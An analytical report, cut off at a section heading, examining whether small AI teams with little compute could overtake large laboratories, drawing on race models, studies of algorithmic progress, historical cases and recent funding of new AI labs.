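These results agree in direction with *Racing to the Precipice*, but the numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at exactly that speed. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. He also gives every company the same compute, so a fourth company is as large as each of the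 other three. A small team with a thousandth of the compute would presumably add much less pressure unless its methods made up for it.

Gan finds that if all the companies immediately published their discoveries about making AI more capable, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead by going faster. This is compatible with the table above because the companies share a different kind of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but not how to match them, while Gan's companies all get the same methods. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores some of the competition.

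Companies can also benefit from knowing what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing AI at any time but can't start again. As the more advanced firm progresses, the danger to both grows or stays the same, and it disappears only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at some limited level of technology, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If each finds out only after a long delay, neither may ever want to stop first, and they can race until disaster is certain. Both firms also keep going if each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop.

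It is uncertain how far real decision-makers would follow any of these theories. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a simplified AI race in which they could develop safely or take risks to go faster. Risk-taking did not rise steadily as the number of players increased from three to five, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

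Fudenberg and Koh's result is particularly worrying for a race with many small teams. Five large companies can watch one another's data centres and product releases, so they may be able to tell whether a rival has really slowed down. They would find it much harder to tell whether one of a hundred small laboratories had stopped, especially if its method needed few chips. The large companies would then have a reason to keep going even if every small laboratory had given up.

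## Whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones

To overtake a project with a thousand times its compute, a small team needs a private improvement that is very large, cheap to test and hard for anyone else to find. If progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, an organisation with hundreds of researchers will find more of them than a team of five, and if most of them leak, as Hanson expects, nobody gets far ahead. If progress comes from a few large ideas, one might be enough for a small team, but only if its value becomes clear before anyone has spent a lot of money on it.

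Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier AI company regularly discovers ways to save compute. He says many save a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and occasionally one saves a factor of 10. If their effects multiplied, a team would need 38 of the small advances, ten of the medium ones or three of the large ones to save a factor of a thousand.

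### Measuring single advances

Researchers usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same result. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit only with a lot of compute. Among the compute-dependent advances, they estimate from published results a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each word. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each word, are compute-independent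 and have gains of about 1.7.

They also trained small models of the GPT-2 type with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured what each method added:

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
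| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention uses a chip's memory more efficiently, which saves time without reducing the amount of calculation. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention and sparse attention save memory or calculation, which matters most for large models and long texts. Both made the smaller model clearly worse.

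Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their two groups, but the evidence is fairly weak. Every gain moved closer to 1 in the larger model. The combined gain of 3.5 fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for methods that should help at any scale, and neither of the compute-dependent methods had started to help. The figure for sparse attention may also be wrong, because the larger model reached a lower loss with it than without it, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The experiments do show that a test on a small model can overstate or understate a method's benefit.

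Josephson, one of the paper's authors, drew a stronger conclusion in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, and that whoever has the most compute is best placed to find the next one. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The programmer with eight chips could not run experiments of that size, but a laboratory with 1,700 could run them every week.

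### One large idea and a lot of scaling

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to trace progress to individual ideas. They started from Epoch AI's older estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

The researchers first took a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components gave a gain of less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, predicted a total of 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x because the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below 100x.

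They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Epoch AI's example of the transformer's growing advantage comes from this experiment. The revised figures are a gain of 7.9 at a fairly poor level of performance and 29 at a better one.

This follows from the scaling law L = E + A/C^b. If the old method has exponent b and the new one has a larger exponent b′, the gain is proportional to C^(b′/b − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b′ is 20% larger than b, using a thousand times as much compute makes the gain about four times as large.

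Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. There they get a total gain of 3,360, which is the product of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022 with a model it called Chinchilla
- about 2.6 from everything else they included

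On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress and the better balance for another 16%. On these figures, most of the progress in methods has come from two large advances.

Progress that comes from a few large ideas can still look smooth from year to year. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers and invents nothing new. Its models become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't improve at all relative to another transformer. A steady trend in efficiency could therefore come from a single idea and a growing budget, so it isn't good evidence for the steady supply of new ideas that Hanson's view might suggest.

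The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and that the study extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest advances still made up most of the gain if the difference between the scaling exponents was a quarter larger or smaller. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs. The total gain they found is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain, and better data or many small improvements could account for the rest.

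Data may be the larger part of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data saved a factor of 12 and better methods a factor of 3.7. Together they saved a factor of only about 15, so these gains overlap as well. The public collections improved through a long series of better scrapes and filters, which is much closer to Hanson's picture of progress through detailed practice.

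This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both studies find that later changes in method did little for small models. Patel and Han suspect that those changes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with a small model can't measure.

### Why gains that appear at scale favour the large project

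Suppose the small team in the earlier example, with 1 unit of compute against the large project's 1,000, finds a method that multiplies effective compute by 5 at the team's scale, and this multiplier grows with the 0.2 power of compute. If both use the method, the team has an effective compute of 5, and the large project, with a multiplier of nearly 20, has about 20,000. The ratio between them rises from 1,000 to about 4,000. If the team keeps the method secret, it still has an effective compute of only 5 against the large project's 1,000.

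The small team may also discard an idea that would work at a larger scale. For example, a method might have a gain of 0.5 at one unit of compute, with the gain growing as the 0.3 power of compute. If the team tests it with one unit, it needs twice as much compute as the old method, so the team will probably drop it. The method breaks even at about ten units. A large project that tests it with 100 units sees a gain of about 2, and in a full training run the gain is about 4.

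Multi-query attention had a somewhat similar history. In 2019 it made a translation model produce text about twelve times as fast, but it spread slowly because memory wasn't a serious problem for the models of the time. It became common once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A small team that finds something impressive on eight chips therefore has to persuade someone with more chips to test it properly, which means revealing the idea.

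Open-weight models reduce this problem for some ideas. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the same kind of training works well on much stronger models. A small team can now download such a model and use it to test ideas for the later stages of training.

### Four ideas and what became of them

Sutskever's two colleagues on AlexNet were Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student at the University of Toronto, and Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised them both. Training on the two gaming cards took five or six days, and the network won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network's general design came from Yann LeCun's work in the 1980s. The Toronto group mainly added a way to train a much larger network of this kind on cheap hardware, and Fei-Fei Li's team had provided a million labelled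 pictures to train it on.

Google bought the group's three-person company a few months later, reportedly for $44 million. AlexNet soon became obsolete. By 2019, newer methods matched its performance with 1/44 of the compute, according to a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Its inventors profited from it, but the companies that built products on deep learning earned far more.

Eight researchers at Google invented the transformer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in their paper ran on a single machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10^19 operations in total. The programmer with eight rented H100s could repeat them in about three and a half hours.

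Sanderson and colleagues get their 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer from the original paper's translation results, so the advantage was already very large on one machine. This is evidence against the claim that the largest advances need a lot of compute to discover. However, the inventors had colleagues, software and salaries from Google, and the estimate leaves out failed experiments.

Google's rivals benefited at least as much as Google did. All eight authors eventually left, several to found companies, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer.

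Muon is a more recent and much smaller advance. It is an optimiser, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most developers had used one called Adam or its variant AdamW. Muon adjusts each update so that it is about equally strong in all directions, whereas a few directions tend to dominate Adam's updates. Keller Jordan began developing it in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible, and Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it made the record run 1.35 times as fast. They also used it to match the largest GPT-2 model for $175 of compute.

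The Chinese company Moonshot then made Muon work at scale. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added a standard technique called weight decay, adjusted the size of the updates, and trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam. Moonshot went on to use Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of this success to luck, because Muon happened to suit both the way software stored data at the time and Kimi's design, which has many small components.

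By 2026, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash were also being trained with Muon, according to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026). The paper also finds that Muon tends to make fast progress early in training and slow down later. The idea got Jordan a good job at OpenAI, where he now works, and made training cheaper for several Chinese developers. But a factor of 2 is far short of a factor of 1,000, and anyone could use the method because Jordan published it.

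The contest that produced Muon also shows what a long series of small ideas can do. The blogger varunneal reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2, a factor of 20. Muon's original speedup, a factor of 1.35, is about a tenth of that on a logarithmic scale, though later refinements to Muon also contributed. A forum post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, lists 16 changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each, or 28 seconds altogether. One of them, Polar Express, came from mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). The contest is a strong example in Hanson's favor, although its design may encourage small changes.

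The fourth idea comes closest to a lone researcher beating the large projects. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a "tiny recursive model" with only 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, is the only author. The model starts with a guess at the answer and a sort of scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the guess, and repeats the process up to 16 times.

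The model solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% and 4.9%. Training for these puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $900 at $3 an hour for each chip. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the paper won first prize in the competition's paper awards.

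The model can do nothing else, however. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on puzzles of the same kind, with a thousand altered versions of each, while the language models were general systems. Adding layers made its results worse on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, probably because there was so little data, so it's unclear whether a larger version would be more capable. Even in her own comparison, Grok 4 did better, with 66.7% and 16%.

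She also built on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which another team had published earlier that year. That model scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with a more complicated design and four times as many parameters. Researchers are still working on the approach, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen papers that analyse or modify such models. So far the work has mostly benefited other researchers. Finding a way to give a tiny model the range of a large one would be the kind of advance that Byrnes expects, but solving puzzles well is only weak evidence that this is possible.

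### What it costs to test an idea

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 36 advances in pretraining used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no calculation, because they only rearranged existing calculations to run faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for instance, spreads a model over many chips, so its inventors needed many chips to test it.

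These figures are encouraging for small teams, but they leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at large scale. They also give every advance equal weight and can't include anything closed laboratories have kept secret.

Costs are also rising. Among advances that needed substantial computation, the number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the price of computing has fallen only 1.3-fold. If this continues, a typical advance in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. At the price Byrnes's commenter gave, that many operations cost roughly $670,000. The programmer couldn't afford that, but a laboratory of thirty people could try dozens of such ideas a year.

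The large companies spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three of them:

| Company | Research compute in about one year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

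OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. A small team that could go straight to the right idea would save most of that. If MiniMax and Z.ai could have copied everything they needed from the leaders, they would presumably have spent a much larger share of their budgets on final training runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax's share was higher, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's, and the estimates are rough.

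Companies can also turn compute directly into small improvements. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents work on an optimiser contest that grew out of the one that produced Muon. The agents did about 10,000 training runs on roughly 14,000 chip-hours and cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. A small team could pay for that once, but a large project could do the same for every part of its system. If progress comes mainly from many small advances, automated research will probably make a project's size more important than it is now.

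### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Hanson, published a study in 2020 of sudden jumps in past technologies. Its researchers went through nearly forty measures, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and looked for single events that had advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They found ten clear cases. The largest was probably the atomic bomb, which was worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram. (They found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.)

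Ten cases are enough to show that large jumps happen, but the study doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers mostly looked where somebody had already suspected a jump. The list offers little evidence that small teams make such jumps. It includes the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge, the first intercontinental missile and two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Governments or large companies paid for all of these, and the ship and the bridge were jumps mainly because somebody paid to build something much bigger than before.

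The best case for a small team is the 1987 discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. Two university groups in Texas and Alabama found it together, with modest equipment. They built on a discovery at IBM the year before, and a group in Beijing announced the same kind of material within weeks.

### How long a finder stays alone

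The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it's normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had others too if the first publication hadn't made further work pointless.

The ideas behind modern AI fit this pattern fairly well. A Swiss group led by Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks that were much like AlexNet and also ran on graphics cards. Researchers in Southampton published an optimizer closely related to Muon in 2022, but few people noticed.

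But Merton's cases don't show that every discovery has more than one finder. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. By chance alone, no one reaches for about 37% of the apples, one person reaches for another 37%, and two or more people reach for the remaining 26%. So 58% of the apples that are found have only one finder. This simple model predicts three times as many discoveries with two finders as with three. In Merton's cases the ratio is 3.5, which is quite close.

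AI research is crowded. If attempts were spread at random, with an average of three for every idea, only 16% of the ideas that anyone found would have a single finder. But attempts aren't random, because researchers read the same papers and try the obvious things first. A strange idea in an unfashionable field is more likely to have only one finder, and Byrnes expects the decisive idea to be of this kind.

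A small team only needs to be the sole finder for a limited time. In about a fifth of Merton's pairs, the second discovery came within a year, but in roughly a third it took ten years or more. In the earlier example of a race, the team had to keep its idea to itself for nine months and had a 47% chance of avoiding a leak for that long. If the large project would also find the idea independently after two years on average, the team's chance of keeping the idea to itself for nine months falls to about 32%.

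People usually need less time to do something once they know it is possible. According to Epoch AI, a small academic group came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A team that wants to stay ahead therefore has a good reason to hide what its method can do, although secrecy makes it harder to raise the money to scale the method up.

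## What concentrated talent and money have bought

The race to build an aeroplane is the best-known one won by a small team. Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, got $50,000 from the US War Department in 1898 and added roughly $20,000 from Smithsonian funds. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, spent about $1,000 of their own money. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

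The usual figures overstate how unequal the contest was. Langley's money paid for an engineer and mechanics, while the Wrights' $1,000 leaves out their own work. If each brother's time was worth $1,000 a year, a good wage then, four years of work would bring their total to about $9,000. The ratio of Langley's spending to theirs would then fall from 70 to about 8.

Langley had a better engine than the Wrights, with more than four times the power. He had also flown unmanned models, one of which covered about a kilometre in 1896. His full-sized aircraft was largely a bigger version of them, and its pilot had never flown anything. The Wrights thought the unsolved problem was control. They tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and made hundreds of glider flights before they added an engine.

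So a small team can beat a much richer one if the missing idea is cheap to test and the rich project is scaling up something else. This case can't show how often that happens. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, also failed after spending around $100,000 on a huge steam-powered flying machine. But many people with little money failed too, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their gliders.

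Famous successes by small teams are a selected sample because they leave out the small teams that failed. Suppose that 200 small teams each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and three large projects each have a one-in-three chance. On average, two small teams and one large project will succeed. Someone who reads only about the winners will conclude that small teams do better, although each large project was about 33 times as likely to succeed as each small team.

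### The race to forecast the weather

Computers mattered far more in weather forecasting. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast calculated by hand, and it was wildly wrong. He imagined that 64,000 people calculating together could keep up with the weather. In 1950 a small group around the mathematician John von Neumann and the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first successful forecasts by computer. They used the American army's ENIAC, an early computer, and each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

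Sweden was the first country to make such forecasts routinely, in the autumn of 1954. The American service followed in May 1955, although the United States had most of the world's computers and its armed forces were paying for the research. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swede who had helped to start the American work, had returned to Stockholm and built up a small institute. Sweden had also just finished BESK, for a while one of the fastest computers in the world. Rossby's group used a simple model that treated the atmosphere as one layer. The Americans began with a three-layer model, which was more realistic but at first gave worse forecasts.

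Britain also had computers early, and a much larger weather service than Sweden's, but it didn't make routine computer forecasts until 1965. Once a country had a fast enough machine, a few well-chosen people seem to have mattered more than the size of its budget. But the machine was essential, so Rossby's institute resembles a neolab with a very good cluster more than a programmer with eight chips. The institute's lead of about half a year brought Sweden no lasting advantage.

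### What small teams are better at

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, avoided relying on famous winners by studying more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used what later authors cited to judge whether each work opened a new direction or extended an old one.

A paper's disruption score is D = (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. A high score means that people treat the paper as a new starting point and stop going back to earlier work.

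The scores fell steadily as teams grew. From teams of one to teams of 50, the average rank dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten wrote heavily cited papers more often, but those papers were more likely to develop already popular ideas.

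Most of the difference remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't simply come from original people preferring to work alone. Part of it may come from how the score is calculated. A paper's score falls when later papers cite both it and a work on its reference list. Longer lists make this more likely, and large teams may write longer lists.

Wu, Wang and Evans measured team size by the number of authors, not by funding. By this measure, the eight Google researchers who invented the transformer were a small team, and a group of fifty with billions of dollars would be too. The study is therefore good evidence for small groups but hardly any evidence for small budgets. A large company can get much of the benefit of a small team by letting a few of its people work on their own.

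They also found that small teams' work tends to draw on older and less popular ideas and, if it succeeds, to win attention later. The delay could help a small team with a promising method, because rivals would be slower to notice it, but it could also make raising money harder.

### Meta's purchase of a research team

Chips were evidently not what Meta lacked most. At the start of 2024, Mark Zuckerberg expected the company to own 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, which few rivals could match. Yet its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025.

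Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came over to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Scale deal alone cost about a fifth as much as all the data centres and other equipment Meta paid for that year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and newspapers reported that one researcher had turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. (Meta disputed that figure, and the researcher, Andrew Tulloch, joined a few months later.)

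The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in the spring of 2026, and had released its fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, by 2 September. The strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis' tests, behind two Anthropic models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use that version at the time. In October, Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for second place, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

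Since then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released models that score above Opus 5.5, so Muse Wonder Full has probably dropped to fifth or lower. Meta has done better with cheap models. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5's score and costs $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku. However, it answers fewer knowledge questions correctly and declines to answer 64% of them.

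Meta's spending therefore seems to have brought it close to the front within about fifteen months, but not into the lead. It is hard to tell how much credit the new researchers deserve, because Meta also kept adding chips, reorganised its research and could learn from what others published in the meantime. Still, Meta went from an embarrassing position to third place with similar chips and different people, which is fairly good evidence that talent matters a lot once a company has enough compute.

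Meta's experience suggests that paying more for talent is not enough to gain a lead. It paid some of the highest salaries in the history of science, but its rivals still kept or replaced enough good people to stay ahead.

### xAI's late start

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, several years after the companies it wanted to overtake were founded. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. Its first large data centre, in Memphis, began operating with 100,000 H100 chips after 122 days of construction, and xAI doubled that number in about three more months.

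In July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 model first in the world, a little over two years after the company began. OpenAI took the lead back about four weeks later with GPT-5. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. As of December 2026, the top-ranked models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Grok 4 shows that a newcomer can catch up quickly if it has enough money. xAI assembled a large amount of compute in a few months, which weakens one premise of the case for the best-funded project, that nobody can do this quickly. However, very few people could have raised the money or persuaded suppliers to deliver as fast as Musk did. FutureSearch expects six neolabs to take until the 2030s to build their first frontier models, but these labs have much less compute than xAI had.

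xAI did not need a secret breakthrough for this. It hired experienced people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, used the same general approach as its rivals, and trained on a very large cluster. This is what one would expect if methods spread easily and compute is the main thing that keeps others out. It is also what one would expect if a company that relies on widely known methods can draw level but has no particular reason to stay ahead.

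### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small budget beating large ones. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run took about 57 days. In January 2025 the company released R1, which matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 in computing time, according to a paper the company published in *Nature* that September.

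DeepSeek said the $5.576 million left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of owning the chips. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs used about 10% to 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, the computing behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

DeepSeek wasn't really small either. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before ChatGPT was released. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the two firms had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the widely quoted cost of V3's final training run. On this estimate, that run used about 4% of the chips.

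DeepSeek nevertheless had much less money than OpenAI or Google, and its team of about 200 people came surprisingly close to the frontier with chips their American rivals wouldn't have chosen. Its achievement was getting a similar result with less compute than others. But others had built both kinds of model first, and DeepSeek could study what OpenAI had already shown to be possible.

DeepSeek no longer has a small budget. In November 2026 it closed its second round of outside investment, worth about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026). Its investors include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps control. $15 billion would pay for about 2,700 training runs at the price of V3's final run.

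Yet DeepSeek doesn't have enough chips. In the same week, it was limiting long conversations and the reading of some documents because it lacked computing capacity. The American government had just tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those rented abroad, and Nvidia had stopped shipping its older H100-generation products to China. Money and compute usually go together, so it is hard to tell which matters. DeepSeek now has plenty of money but too little compute, so whether it falls behind may help show which does.

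So far the signs are mixed. DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026, and many companies now use V4 Pro as a standard of comparison. But DeepSeek has lost its reputation for being the cheapest. V4.1 Flash, a recent small model from DeepSeek, cost about four times as much per task as Muse Ember and scored lower on the same tests (33 against 36).

### What the neolabs have raised

Investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024, according to a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, published in Chinese translation as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That is an average of almost $800 million each. The total is less than OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in two years at its present rate. It also depends on which companies count as neolabs. Radical Ventures counts a little over forty, with $40 billion between them, while Leonis includes robot makers and established companies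 such as Mistral.

Only 16 of the 119 disclose any revenue. Leonis also sorted the laboratories by how much it costs to test their main idea and how quickly they could sell the result. The 35 with fairly cheap tests received about 10% of the money, an average of about $270 million each. The other 84, whose ideas are more expensive to test, received an average of about $1 billion each. This is a little surprising if neolabs are supposed to win with ideas that need few resources.

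A laboratory can have a high valuation without having discovered anything. Leonis Capital describes valuations as a recruiting tool, because a new company's shares have to compete with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a large company would pay a senior researcher to stay. The firm guesses that only a few thousand people worldwide could credibly lead a training run near the frontier. If the new company's idea doesn't work, a larger one may still pay well for the team, so investors can expect to recover some of their money.

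Investors still value the leaders far more highly. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner et al., 2026) reports that privately owned AI laboratories were worth about $1.68 trillion in June 2026, with 93.6% of this in companies that build general frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence accounted for almost all of that share. The other 6.4%, about $108 billion, was in all the remaining laboratories combined. The leaders are worth a lot because they already have customers, and a small laboratory could be first without its shareholders becoming rich, so the 6.4% should not be read as the market's estimate of the chance that an outsider wins.

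The best-known neolabs have so far shown the following:

| Company | Began | Raised | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $3 billion in known rounds | No product |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion in its first round | Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | $1.18 billion | No product |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $1.2 billion | A model that predicts computer code well |
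| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | A statement about its productivity |

Safe Superintelligence's known funding rounds come to about $3 billion, although FutureSearch puts its total at about $8 billion. Sutskever said at the start that the company would release nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, so its silence is to be expected whether the research is going well or badly. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. This suggests that Meta wanted the people, but it is little help in judging whether they had found anything.

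Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune other developers' models without managing a cluster. Tinker is useful to researchers, but it isn't a new way of building AI. Late in 2025 the company reportedly sought money at a valuation of $50 billion but did not complete the round. Tulloch, one of its founders, had left for Meta by then, and two more founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A laboratory whose main asset is a few people can lose much of its value within a week if some of them leave.

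Flapping Airplanes aims to train AI with much less data and compute, which is the aim that matters most for a small winner. Its founders have also talked about more modest gains. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of every chip would be enormously valuable, and the company is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, as Stanciuc reports. Spector is surely right about the value, because the world has so many AI chips, and a 10% gain could make a laboratory a very good business. But it would do almost nothing to close a gap of a thousand to one, so the laboratory would be no closer to being first.

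Discovery Loop has been running for only about four months. In the first days its staff built their own systems for storing code, scheduling experiments and writing software, and they have since run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve their models and tools. Dean says that its 43 people are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He does not say what the metrics are, and people who have just built their own tools are likely to judge them favourably. He also does not say how many of the 5,000 attempts led to an improvement.

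### One researcher and a large model

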